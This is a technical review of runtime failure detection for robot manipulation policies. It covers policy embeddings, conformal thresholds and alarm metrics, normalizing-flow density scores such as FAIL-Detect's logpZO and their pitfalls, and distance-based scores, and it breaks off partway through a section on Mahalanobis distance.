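# Predicting robot failure from a policy's internal features: density, distance and probe scores

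## Robot policy embeddings, failure scores and how they are measured

A robot policy maps what a robot senses to what it does next. In manipulation research, where robot arms pick, place, fold and insert things, the policy is now usually a neural network trained on human demonstrations, and it fails often enough to need monitoring. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection for large robot policies, reports success rates as high as 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. A runtime failure detector automates the monitoring. At every step it computes a failure score, a number that should rise as failure becomes more likely. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the robot can stop, back up or ask for help.

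A detector can compute the failure score from policy embeddings, the internal feature vectors that a policy produces at each step before it outputs actions. The policy needs these vectors anyway, so producing them takes no extra computation, and the detector in *SAFE* turns them into a score in under a millisecond. Researchers disagree about whether embeddings carry enough information to tell a failing run from a good one, and about how to extract it.

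### One control step

A small policy is the easiest place to start. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Policy*, introduced a design that several later detectors monitor. At time step $t$ the policy takes in the last few observations. A ResNet-18, a standard image network of modest size, turns each camera image into a vector, with a separate encoder for each camera, and the policy joins the vectors end to end into one observation embedding $O_t$. The action head then starts from a block of random noise the size of an action sequence and cleans it up over $K$ rounds. In each round a second network, $\varepsilon_\theta$, estimates the noise still present, and the policy subtracts a portion of it:

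$$A_t^{k-1} = \alpha\left(A_t^k - \gamma\,\varepsilon_\theta(O_t, A_t^k, k) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)\right)$$

The counter $k$ runs down from $K$ to 0, $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction, and $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ follow a fixed schedule. The final output is an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. The robot executes the first few actions, then takes a new observation and replans.

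The encoder runs once per action chunk, and its embedding $O_t$ enters every round of denoising. $O_t$ is the natural place to read a small policy because there is one vector per call, the policy computes it before any random noise comes in, and everything the action head receives about the scene passes through it. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) build most of their failure scores on this vector, with the robot's own state appended to the image features. For Square, a simulated task in which an arm puts a square nut on a peg, the vector holds 274 numbers and the action chunk holds 160. For a real two-armed robot folding a towel, the counts are 4,176 and 320. Training adjusts the encoder and the action head together to imitate the demonstrations, so the features are those that helped with imitation, whether or not they separate good runs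 from bad.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) does the same job at a much larger scale and takes a written instruction as well. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, describe one with 3.3 billion parameters. Its inputs are two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. Images and text go through a pretrained vision-language model, the backbone, which has 18 layers and carries a vector of 2,048 numbers at each position in its input sequence. Joint angles and actions go through a smaller set of weights, the action expert, with vectors of 1,024 numbers. The two sets of weights interact only in the attention layers, where positions in the sequence exchange information. The action head uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion: the network predicts a velocity $v_\theta$ that carries random noise towards a plausible action chunk, and the policy follows it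 in ten steps of size $\delta = 0.1$,

$$A_t^{\tau+\delta} = A_t^{\tau} + \delta\, v_\theta(A_t^{\tau}, o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $\tau$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished chunk of 50 actions).

A full call to the policy takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Black and colleagues run most of their robots at 50 actions per second and have them execute 25 actions before the next call, without using new observations in between. A detector that reads the policy's embeddings therefore gets a new one only twice a second. If an object slips just after a call, the embeddings don't reflect it until the next call.

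Some VLAs write their actions as discrete tokens, the way a language model writes text. OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, produces one action at a time. π0-FAST, a sibling of π0, produces chunks of actions using the tokenizer from *FAST* (2025). The tokenizer normalises the chunk and applies a discrete cosine transform to each action dimension, which expresses the movement as a mix of slow and fast oscillations. It then converts the coefficients to integers, lists them with the slow components first, and shortens the list by merging frequent combinations. These steps are easy to invert, so the policy can turn predicted tokens back into motion. In the experiments of *FailureSpot* (2026), a detector that scores individual time steps, π0 predicts 50 actions at a time and π0-FAST predicts ten, and both execute five before replanning. OpenVLA predicts and executes one.

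### Where to read a VLA

A VLA offers a great many vectors, one for every layer and every position in the sequence. The detector in *SAFE* takes them from the final layer, just before the policy converts them into token scores (OpenVLA, π0-FAST) or into a velocity (π0). For π0 this still leaves one vector per planned action per flow step, or 500 per call with 50 actions and ten steps, and the detector wants a single one. The experimenters tried the first vector, the last, the average, and the first and last joined together, then kept whichever worked best on held-out rollouts of tasks the detector already knew. (A rollout is one complete attempt by the robot at a task.)

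In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead take vectors from the backbone, at layer 18 in π0.5 (the successor of π0) and layer 16 in Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. They average the vectors for the main camera, the wrist camera and the instruction separately, then join the three averages into one embedding of 6,144 numbers.

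Both groups call their vectors embeddings, but the vectors contain different information. In π0, the image and instruction positions cannot attend to the joint angles or the actions, so a vector from one of those positions reflects only the scene and the instruction, and the same input always gives the same vector. A vector from an action position also reflects the joint angles, the half-finished plan and the random noise the plan started from. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which scores last-layer features of a flow-matching VLA, fixes the starting noise, presumably so that the same scene gets the same score on every call. Detection results also depend on the choice of layer, so claims about what "the embeddings" of a VLA contain need care.

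### Failure, novelty and failure onset

Each rollout, or attempt at a task, gets a single label of success or failure. In LIBERO, a common set of simulated manipulation tasks, a rollout fails if the robot has not finished the task when the time limit runs out.

A state is novel, or out-of-distribution (OOD), when it is unlike the data that engineers used to fit the policy or the detector. A policy can succeed in a novel state and fail in a familiar one. Xu and colleagues gave their towel-folding robot a crumpled towel and put a blue spatula, an object absent from the training data, next to it. The robot still completed the task in 58% of 50 rollouts. In the Square task, the same kind of policy failed in 10% of 1,000 rollouts from the usual starting conditions. For example, the nut slipped out of the gripper or landed tilted on the peg. Those runs may have drifted into unfamiliar states before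 they failed, but nothing in the starting scene indicated that they would fail.

Podolinsky and colleagues define failure onset as the time when the policy makes an obvious mistake, or when progress stalls badly enough to need intervention. They had Google's Gemini label the onset from videos, at about one cent per failed episode, while the annotators for *SAFE* labeled it by hand. The onset is fairly clear when the robot drops a pot, but much vaguer in OpenVLA's usual failure on LIBERO, where the arm freezes or trembles around one position in the middle of the task. Any statistic about early warning is less precise when the onset is vague. *VLA-Scope* (2026) has a different target, since it predicts whether the rollout will eventually fail rather than identifying the steps just before a failure event.

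There are four main views about where failure shows. Xu and colleagues treat failure as departure from successful runs, so a success-only detector, one fitted and calibrated without any failed rollouts, can be enough. *SAFE* argues that failure produces a distinct pattern in the embeddings, and that a probe (a small network trained on embeddings to predict success or failure) can learn to recognise it across tasks. A third view is that failure should be forecast before it happens, for instance with a latent dynamics model, which predicts future embeddings from the present embedding and the planned actions. The fourth is that the policy's actions reveal failure better than its embeddings do, for example through jerky motion or successive plans that contradict each other.

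An engineer can use two of these together. *VLA-FAIL* pairs a feature distance with a check on whether overlapping action chunks agree, and *VLA-Scope* feeds action features and averaged embeddings into one logistic regression.

### From score to alarm

Xu and colleagues, *SAFE* and *FailureSpot* all set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs only the scores of some held-out successful rollouts for calibration. The threshold varies during the rollout, because a score that is normal during a grasp may be unusual during transport. Xu and colleagues split the calibration rollouts into two parts. They use the first to compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each step and a scale $s(t)$ for the spread around it. For each rollout in the second, they find the largest deviation from the average curve, in units of that scale, and they choose $h$ so that a share $1-\alpha$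 of these deviations lie below it. The threshold at step $t$ is $\mu_t + h\,s(t)$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a new successful rollout should stay under the threshold throughout with a probability of at least 95%, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

The false-alarm cap holds only if new rollouts are exchangeable with the calibration rollouts, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their statistics. New tasks and altered scenes break this condition. With thresholds from seen tasks (those that supplied rollouts for fitting the detector), the detector in *SAFE* exceeded its false-alarm target on unseen tasks in three of five benchmarks. When Xu and colleagues changed the scene on real robots and kept the old thresholds, some scores flagged nearly every successful rollout. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to fix this by changing the data used for probe training and calibration. Even with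 exchangeable rollouts, the cap does not guarantee any detection rate. Random scores would also satisfy it, but would flag failures no more often than successes. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore also calibrate for a minimum rate of early detection, but on 4 to 7 of their 14 runs, depending on the target, the procedure could not certify any threshold.

### Counting alarms

Suppose a robot fails 20 of 100 attempts. A detector raises an alarm in 16 of the 20 failures and in 8 of the 80 successes.

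| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (true-positive rate, TPR) | share of failed rollouts with an alarm | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate, FPR) | share of successful rollouts with an alarm at any step | 8 of 80 = 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the detection rate and the share of successes without an alarm | (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85% |
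| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of rollouts with an alarm that do fail | 16 of 24 = 67% |

Plain accuracy would be misleading in this example, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right 80 times out of 100. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. *FailureSpot* reports balanced accuracy over individual time steps, so its figures are not comparable with those computed over whole rollouts.

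Precision is what an operator experiences, and it depends on how often the robot fails. With $\pi$ for the share of rollouts that fail, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

The real-robot data in *SAFE* contain 30 successes and 30 failures per task, and on such a set the example detector would reach a precision of 89%. In the simulated Can task of Xu and colleagues, where the robot moves a drink can between bins, the policy succeeds 98% of the time. In 100 rollouts of that task, the same detector would produce about ten false alarms and 1.6 true ones. Its precision would be 14%, although its balanced accuracy would still be 85%. A detector that performs well on a test set with many failures can therefore produce mostly false alarms on a policy that usually succeeds.

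Unlike the four measures in the table, ROC-AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed rollout scores above a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. Because a single threshold crossing is enough to raise an alarm, *SAFE* compares rollouts by the highest score each one reaches. LIBERO ends a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds and lets failures run to the time limit, so failed rollouts are always longer. A detector that merely counted elapsed steps would therefore achieve a perfect ROC-AUC, and LIBERO results that don't correct for this are suspect. *SAFE* corrects for it by cutting every rollout of a task to the length of the shortest one, which discards whatever happens later.

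Detection time is the step at which the score first crosses the threshold. *SAFE* expresses it as a fraction of the rollout, averages it over failed rollouts, and assigns a value of 1 when there is no alarm. Xu and colleagues measure it from the start of the rollout and average it over test rollouts. A low detection time by itself doesn't show that a detector is good, since one that raises an alarm at the first step of every rollout has the lowest possible value. It also doesn't show whether the alarm came before the mistake.

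The early detection rate is the share of failed rollouts in which the alarm comes no later than the annotated onset of failure. If 6 of the 16 correct alarms in the example came after the robot had already dropped the object, the detection rate would stay at 80%, but the early detection rate would be 50%. An alarm at the first step counts as early regardless of what triggered it, so the early detection rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate. Podolinsky and colleagues plot the two rates against each other and report the area under the curve.

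## Density models fitted to successful rollouts

### The case for modelling only success

One reason to train a detector only on successes is that a policy can fail in many ways. Xu and colleagues show six failures from a single policy on the Square task, including one in which the gripper never picks up the nut. As policies improve, engineers give them longer tasks, which bring unanticipated failures. A classifier trained on older failures may miss these, and collecting new examples means letting a robot drop and spill things until there are enough. Successful demonstrations already exist because the policy learned from them.

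A policy is also likely to perform worse in states that are rare among successful rollouts, because imitation learning corrects its actions only at the states in the demonstrations. Far from those states, training barely constrains the policy's actions, and a poor action tends to move the robot even further away.

So the proposal is to fit a probability density to features from successful runs, and to raise an alarm when the density at the current features is low. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, helps to show what this takes for granted. For a single observation $O$, the best test of failure against success ranks observations by the ratio

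$$\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(O)}{p_{\text{success}}(O)}.$$

A density detector has no failure data for fitting the numerator, so it in effect treats the numerator as a constant. This approximation is reasonable if failures are spread widely across feature space, but poor if they cluster in states that successful runs also visit.

### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow estimates a density by way of an invertible function $f$, which turns feature vectors into vectors of the same length that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Probability can't appear or vanish along the way. In one dimension, a small interval of width $dx$ around $x$ becomes an interval of width $|f'(x)|\,dx$ around $z = f(x)$. Both must hold the same probability, so $p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x))\,|f'(x)|$. In many dimensions, the matrix of partial derivatives (the Jacobian) takes the place of the derivative, and its determinant measures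 how much $f$ stretches volume near $x$:

$$\log p_X(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

Training adjusts $f$ to make this quantity as large as possible on the successful data.

Computing the determinant for an arbitrary network takes a lot of computation, so designers pick layers that make it easy. *RC-NF* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor for robot manipulation, uses affine coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two halves and leaves one unchanged. A small network reads the unchanged half and computes a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for the other half $x_1$, which becomes $\gamma \odot x_1 + \beta$, where $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. The log-determinant of the layer is then the sum of $\log|\gamma_i|$, so even with twelve such steps stacked, computing RC-NF's exact log-density takes little more computation than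 one pass through the network.

### Continuous flows and flow matching

A continuous normalizing flow replaces the stack of layers with a velocity field $v(x, s)$. A point starts at its feature vector at time $s = 0$, follows $dx/ds = v(x, s)$, and arrives in the noise distribution at $s = 1$. (The action head of π0 runs the other way, from noise to actions.)

The density formula follows from the change of variables applied to one short step. In time $\delta$ the point moves from $x$ to $x + \delta v$, and the Jacobian of that move is the identity matrix plus $\delta\,\partial v/\partial x$. For small $\delta$, its determinant is $1 + \delta\,\nabla\!\cdot v$, where the divergence $\nabla\!\cdot v = \sum_i \partial v_i/\partial x_i$ measures how fast neighbouring points spread apart. Adding up the logarithms over all the steps gives

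$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_Z(x_1) + \int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v(x_s, s)\,ds.$$

Flow matching is a way to train $v$ without integrating anything during training. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, each training example pairs an observation $O$ from the demonstrations with a vector of Gaussian noise $Z$, and picks a time $s$ between 0 and 1. The point $O[s] = O + s(Z - O)$ lies on the straight line between them, and the network $f_\theta$ has to predict the direction of that line:

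$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left\|f_\theta(O[s], s) - (Z - O)\right\|^2.$$

Many such lines pass close to any given point, so the network learns their average direction. As a group, the successful observations that follow this averaged field end up distributed like Gaussian noise, although an individual observation doesn't end at the noise vector it was paired with in training.

### The scores lopO and logpZO

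FAIL-Detect, by Xu and colleagues, trains a flow model on the policy's embeddings of human demonstrations and derives two failure scores from it. In simulation, the flow network is a quarter of the size of the policy network.

The failure score lopO is the negative log-density of the observation, $-\log p(O)$, because a low density counts as a sign of failure. To compute $\log p(O)$, the detector integrates the velocity field from the new observation $O$ to the noise end, accumulates the divergence along the path, and adds the log-density of the noise vector $Z_O$ where the path ends.

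The divergence takes the most computation. It is a sum of one partial derivative per feature, and calculating it exactly requires a separate derivative pass for each, which means 274 passes per integration step for Square and 4,176 for the towel. Random estimates need less computation but add noise to the score. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, had the same problem when they wanted to compare the densities of two policies, and they also looked for a formula without the divergence.

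The score logpZO, which Xu and colleagues introduced, keeps only the end point. The log-density of a Gaussian vector is $-\tfrac12\|Z_O\|^2$ plus a constant, so the score is simply

$$\text{logpZO}(O) = \|Z_O\|^2.$$

An observation gets a high score if the flow sends it far from the origin. The detector never converts the density at $Z_O$ back into a density at $O$, so it doesn't have to integrate a divergence. Xu and colleagues expected logpZO to work better than lopO for this reason. But the divergence term also carries information, as an example with a single feature shows.

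### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the only feature is $x$, and in successful runs it follows a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. The flow is then linear, $z = (x - 10)/2$, and stretches every interval by the same factor of one half. The density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12 z^2 - \log 2 - \tfrac12\log 2\pi.$$

Only the first term depends on $x$, so dropping the stretch term doesn't change how the score ranks any two points. At $x = 11$, $z^2$ is 0.25 and the density is 0.18. At $x = 15$, $z^2$ is 6.25 and the density is 0.009.

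Now let $x$ be the opening of the gripper, on a scale where successful runs spend half their time near $-1$ (closed) and half near $+1$ (open), each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A half-open gripper, $x = 0$, almost never occurs in a successful run, and could mean that the fingers have jammed. A one-dimensional flow can't change the order of points, so it has to send each value of $x$ to the value of $z$ with the same percentile. That fixes both scores:

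| Gripper opening $x$ | Density $p(x)$ | Noise value $z$ | logpZO score $z^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (half-open) | 0.000007 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (typical open) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.41 | 1.99 |
| 1.6 | 0.011 | 3.2 | 10.3 |

The half-open gripper is the most suspicious state in the table by density, more than 100,000 times less likely than a typical open one, but the least suspicious state possible by logpZO. This is because the flow maps all values between $-0.4$ and $0.4$ to an interval of noise values less than 0.004 wide at the centre of the Gaussian. The stretch term in the full density formula accounts for this compression, but logpZO omits it.

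Policy embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so the flow can place such a gap in more ways, but the gap must still lie somewhere between the regions that hold the open and closed states. Manipulation tasks involve many discrete changes (holding or not holding, drawer open or shut), so these gaps should be common. How often failures fall into them is an empirical question.

### The one-step version

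The example assumes that the detector follows the velocity field all the way from $s = 0$ to $s = 1$, as the main text of Xu and colleagues describes. Their appendix sets out the procedure for logpZO step by step, and there a single step of full length replaces the integration:

$$Z_O = O + f_\theta(O, 0).$$

This changes what the score measures. At $s = 0$, the training point $O[s]$ is just $O$. If training draws the noise $Z$ independently of the observation, as is usual, $O$ gives the network no information about $Z$. The best prediction of $Z - O$ is then its average over the noise, which is $-O$ because the noise has mean zero. A perfectly trained network would therefore return $Z_O = 0$ for every successful observation, rather than a sample of Gaussian noise.

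In a real network, whatever remains in $Z_O$ is prediction error. The one-step score therefore measures how badly the network reproduces its input with the sign flipped, a simple task it was trained on using only successful data. This makes the score similar to reconstruction error. It may still be a good novelty score, since networks tend to make larger errors on inputs they haven't been trained on. But if the experiments used the one-step version, the good results of logpZO are weak evidence for density estimation itself.

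### How FAIL-Detect performed

Xu and colleagues tested nine scores that need no failure data. The simulations covered four tasks from Robomimic, a standard benchmark for imitation learning: Square, Can, Transport (one arm takes a hammer out of a closed container and hands it to another arm) and Toolhang (the robot assembles a frame from several parts). To create an unfamiliar condition, they moved the camera up by 10 cm mid-rollout, as if someone had bumped it. The flow-matching policy's success rate fell from 85% to 63% on Transport, from 98% to 84% on Can and from 77% to 53% on Toolhang. They ran 2,000 test rollouts per task with the bumped camera and 1,000 without. They set the thresholds using 747 to 989 successful rollouts per task with the camera in its normal place, so these detectors can require a lot of data even though none of it has to come from failures.

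In the hardware tests, two Franka arms either folded a red towel twice and pushed it to a corner of the table, or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. The disturbances were a person tugging at the towel after the first fold, the crumpled towel with the spatula, and a green cleaning towel in place of the usual white one. Each setting had 50 rollouts, or 20 when the threshold came from the altered scene.

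Two of the competing scores, STAC and PCA-kmeans, were existing methods. STAC samples 256 action chunks at every step and measures how much successive batches differ where they overlap in time. PCA-kmeans measures the distance from the current features to the nearest of 64 cluster centres.

The simulations with the flow-matching policy give sixteen comparisons (four tasks, with and without the camera bump, on two accuracy measures). The score logpZO was among the best three in eleven of them. Random network distillation (RND), a novelty score based on a network's error in copying a fixed random network, was among the best three in ten, and STAC in nine. logpZO also came first most often, though Xu and colleagues report nine first places in a figure caption and ten in the text. STAC came first four times and RND twice.

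The choice of accuracy measures matters more. One is balanced accuracy. The other, weighted accuracy, is

$$\beta\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\beta)\cdot(1-\text{FPR}),$$

where $\beta$ is the share of rollouts that succeed. On a task where the policy nearly always succeeds, this is almost the same as the detection rate. In the Can task with the normal camera, a detector that raised an alarm in every single rollout would get a weighted accuracy of 98%. Xu and colleagues remark that logpZO did especially well on weighted accuracy, while RND struck a better balance between catching failures and leaving successes alone. An operator who cares about false alarms should therefore read the lead of logpZO over RND as smaller than the count of wins suggests.

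On hardware, logpZO ranked in the top three in nine of twelve comparisons and came first in seven. RND ranked in the top three in eight but never came first, and PCA-kmeans ranked in the top three in seven and came first in one. The samples are small. With the green towel, for example, the flow-matching policy failed in 12 of 50 rollouts, so each missed failure lowers the detection rate by about eight percentage points.

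Xu and colleagues also report average balanced accuracies of about 76% in simulation and 74% on hardware. Both averages use the best candidate score in each case, chosen after the results were known. A team with no failed rollouts can't compare the candidates, so it has to choose one score in advance. That score's average will be lower unless it is the best in every case.

### Timing and the comparison with STAC

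The learned scores look best on detection time. In simulation, logpZO was among the three fastest methods in seven of eight settings and the fastest in three. On average, it raised alarms before a successful run would have finished, while STAC usually raised them later. On Square, a successful run takes 151 steps on average, and STAC's mean detection time was 352 steps.

Part of this gap comes from the threshold. Xu and colleagues ran STAC as originally designed, with a constant threshold for the whole rollout, but used a time-varying threshold for their own scores. When they gave STAC a time-varying threshold, its detection time on Square dropped to 119 steps and its weighted accuracy doubled from 38% to 76%. On Transport with the bumped camera, however, its weighted accuracy fell from 72% to 46%.

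STAC's long computing time is harder to fix. On one A6000 graphics card, STAC took 1.45 seconds per step on both Square and Transport, while logpZO took 0.04 seconds on Square and 0.033 on Transport. Sampling fewer action chunks would speed STAC up but make its statistic noisier. Xu and colleagues left STAC out of the hardware tests because it was too slow to run in real time.

The score curves are perhaps the most encouraging evidence. In the examples Xu and colleagues show, logpZO jumps when the nut slips out of the gripper, when both arms let go of the hammer and when a fold fails. However, they noticed that the learned scores sometimes tracked simple robot state, such as whether the gripper was open, more closely than the camera features. The scores also use only the last two observation steps. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*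 (2026) addresses that limit by scoring a longer window of past observations and actions. It also sets its threshold from successful rollouts.

Other groups have since used logpZO as a baseline. Römer and colleagues tested it on simulated and real tasks, with policies that included vision-language-action models. It reached a balanced accuracy of 64%, the best of the four existing scores they tried.

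### When a flow rates the wrong things as likely

Machine-learning researchers doubted density as a novelty score well before anyone used it on robots. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained flows on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The flows then gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers, which they hadn't trained on, than to the CIFAR-10 images. This is partly because the house-number pictures vary less and lie near the centre of the broad region that the CIFAR-10 images cover, where the density is high.

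Robots can fail in ways that look ordinary, as when OpenVLA's arm freezes in the middle of a task. If successful runs often pass through the position where the arm stops, each frame of the frozen arm looks normal, so we shouldn't expect a density model that scores single observations to assign those frames low density.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced much of the problem to the fact that flows trained on pixels learn correlations between neighbouring pixels, which nearly all natural images share, but little about what the picture shows. They also found that flows did much better on features from a pretrained image network. This supports FAIL-Detect, which fits its flow to encoder features, but only to the extent that the policy's encoder represents the things that go wrong.

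The problem can also occur when a flow models object positions instead of pixels. In one test by Zhou and colleagues, a robot carries a book towards the wrong compartment of a desk caddy. Their full model distinguishes abnormal time steps from normal ones with a ROC-AUC of 97%. Without the component that encodes how the objects move relative to each other, the ROC-AUC drops to 10%, where guessing would give 50%. This means that in about nine out of ten pairs of one abnormal and one normal step, the reduced model rated the abnormal step as more likely. Both models were trained on the same successful demonstrations, so a flow can assign high density to failures when its inputs leave out the relevant relation.

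### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic difficulty, which would remain even if the flow estimated the density without error. Take any invertible function $g$ and describe the same states by $y = g(x)$. No information is lost, but by the change of variables the density becomes

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|g'(x)|},$$

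and the factor $|g'(x)|$ can differ from point to point. The gripper example shows how far this can go. Describe each opening by its percentile among successful runs, and the density becomes 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. The half-open gripper is now exactly as likely as the fully open one.

The ratio $p_{\text{fail}}/p_{\text{success}}$ doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. A success-only detector replaces the numerator with a constant. Since a density that is constant in one set of coordinates is not constant in another, choosing the coordinates amounts to making an assumption about where failures lie.

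Training shapes the coordinates of a policy embedding for choosing actions, so they aren't random, and states that call for different actions should lie apart. But I see no guarantee that two training runs of the same policy would stretch the same regions.

 Results for density scores on one encoder may therefore not carry over to another.

In one dimension, logpZO avoids this problem because it depends only on a point's percentile, which doesn't change when the coordinates are stretched. But ignoring the stretch is also why logpZO gave the half-open gripper a passing score. In more dimensions, many different flows map the same features to Gaussian noise, and a change of coordinates can change which one training finds.

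### Typical and likely are different things

A Gaussian's density is highest at its centre, but in many dimensions samples almost never land near it. The squared norm of standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions has mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$, so with 512 features the mean is 512 and the standard deviation is 32. Successful observations, after full integration to noise, should therefore lie in a thin shell around the origin.

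FAIL-Detect raises an alarm only when the score is too high. With a one-sided threshold at about 565, which about 5% of Gaussian noise vectors exceed, an observation with a squared norm of 100 would not trigger an alarm, even though it would lie almost 13 standard deviations below the mean and so hardly any successful run would produce it.

A second, lower threshold fixes this and can be set from the same calibration rollouts. But a two-sided test still checks only the length of the noise vector. A vector of ordinary length would pass even if one coordinate were 22.6 standard deviations from the mean and all the others were zero. The one-step version of logpZO should use only an upper threshold, because a value near zero there means that the network's prediction was accurate.

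### Flows on object positions

Since density depends on the coordinates, an engineer can choose coordinates with a physical meaning, as Zhou and colleagues do in RC-NF. A segmentation model outlines the relevant objects in the camera image, and the monitor samples points from each outline and tracks them over a short time window. The flow models where those points should be, given the robot's joint positions and the task. It trains only on successful demonstrations and does not use the policy's embeddings.

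RC-NF was tested on LIBERO tasks with three induced faults: a gripper that stays open when it should grasp, an object that slips because the simulator sets the gripper's friction to zero, and a movement towards the wrong compartment. RC-NF reached an average ROC-AUC of 93%, against 72% for FAIL-Detect and 85% for GPT-5, which was prompted once a second to judge the scene. Without the robot's state, ROC-AUC for the open gripper fell from 93% to 63%, because an untouched object looks normal unless one knows that the gripper should have closed around it.

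The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about failure detection. Zhou and colleagues label every step before the fault as normal and every step after it as abnormal, so a score that only rose with time would do well. The curve they plot for RC-NF stays flat until the fault, which is evidence that its score doesn't just track time. They also introduced the faults themselves, and a policy's own mistakes may be less abrupt.

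In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) suggest that the choice of coordinates may matter more than the flow. Their best method also tracks object positions but fits no density model. It measures how far each object strays from the nearest expert trajectory and whether the objects still move together in the usual way. They compared it with seven baselines, including lopO and logpZO, on failures such as grasping the wrong item or putting it in the wrong place. The object-tracking method's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that rewards catching failures with few false alarms, averaged 0.81 on each of their two datasets over ten training runs. No baseline scored above 0.44 on one dataset or 0.35 on the other.

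Object tracking only works when there are distinct objects to track. Rolland and colleagues therefore left out tasks with fluids or deformable materials, which would rule out both the towel and the spill in Xu and colleagues' hardware tests.

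## Distance to stored features

A flow has to be trained, and its score is only as good as the fit. A simpler success-only detector stores the embeddings of successful runs and measures how far each new embedding lies from them. Like a density model, it treats an unfamiliar embedding as a sign of possible failure. The choice of distance matters a lot because the features of an embedding differ in scale, correlate with one another and often number in the thousands.

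### Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours and clusters

Euclidean distance adds up squared differences over all features, regardless of how much each one normally varies. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated features with mean zero, and that across successful runs the first has variance 4 and the second 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean. But (2, 0) is one standard deviation from the mean, which is ordinary, while (0, 2) is four standard deviations away, which almost never happens in a successful run.

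Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If $\mu$ is the mean of the stored embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, then

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

In the example, $(2,0)$ has a distance of $\sqrt{4/4} = 1$ and $(0,2)$ has a distance of $\sqrt{4/0.25} = 4$. The inverse covariance also accounts for correlations between features. If two features normally rise together, a step where one is high and the other is low has a large distance, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

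Up to a constant, $-\tfrac12 d_M^2$ is the log-density of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, so this score is the simplest density model. The distance avoids part of the coordinate problem that Le Lan and Dinh raised. It stays the same under a linear change of coordinates $y = Ax + b$, because $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$ and the factors of $A$ cancel, but a non-linear change still alters it.

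The k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance uses no mean and no covariance. It is the average distance from the new embedding to the $k$ closest stored ones, so it depends only on what successful runs did in that neighbourhood. The cosine version replaces Euclidean distance with

$$1 - \frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which compares directions and ignores lengths. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) are 2.8 apart in Euclidean terms but have a cosine distance of zero. This helps if embeddings vary in length for reasons unrelated to the task, and hurts if the length itself changes when something goes wrong.

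PCA-k-means compresses the stored embeddings. Principal component analysis (PCA) projects them onto the few directions in which they vary most, and k-means then places a fixed number of centroids among the projected points. The score is the distance from a new embedding, projected the same way, to the nearest centroid. Liu and colleagues (2024) devised the method for image embeddings from a visual world model, to supplement a classifier trained on failures. Xu and colleagues and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) both adapted it as a baseline fitted only to successful runs, with 64 centroids.

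PCA keeps the directions in which successful runs differ most from each other, so it can discard a direction in which they hardly differ but a failure stands out. In the two-feature example, keeping one direction means keeping only the first feature, which puts the point (0, 2) exactly on the mean. PCA-k-means was the weakest distance score on seen tasks in both *SAFE* and the tests of Podolinsky and colleagues. Xu and colleagues write that distance-based methods perform worse than other novelty detectors, but PCA-k-means is the only distance-based method they tested, so their experiments provide little evidence against Mahalanobis or k-NN.

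### One Gaussian for a whole task

In a manipulation task, the embeddings of phases such as reaching, grasping and carrying probably form separate groups, but a single Gaussian has to cover them all. The gripper in the density example spends half its time near $-1$ (closed) and half near $+1$ (open), with a standard deviation of 0.2 around each value. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 1.04, so a half-open gripper has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, the lowest possible, while a typical open gripper has a distance of 0.98.

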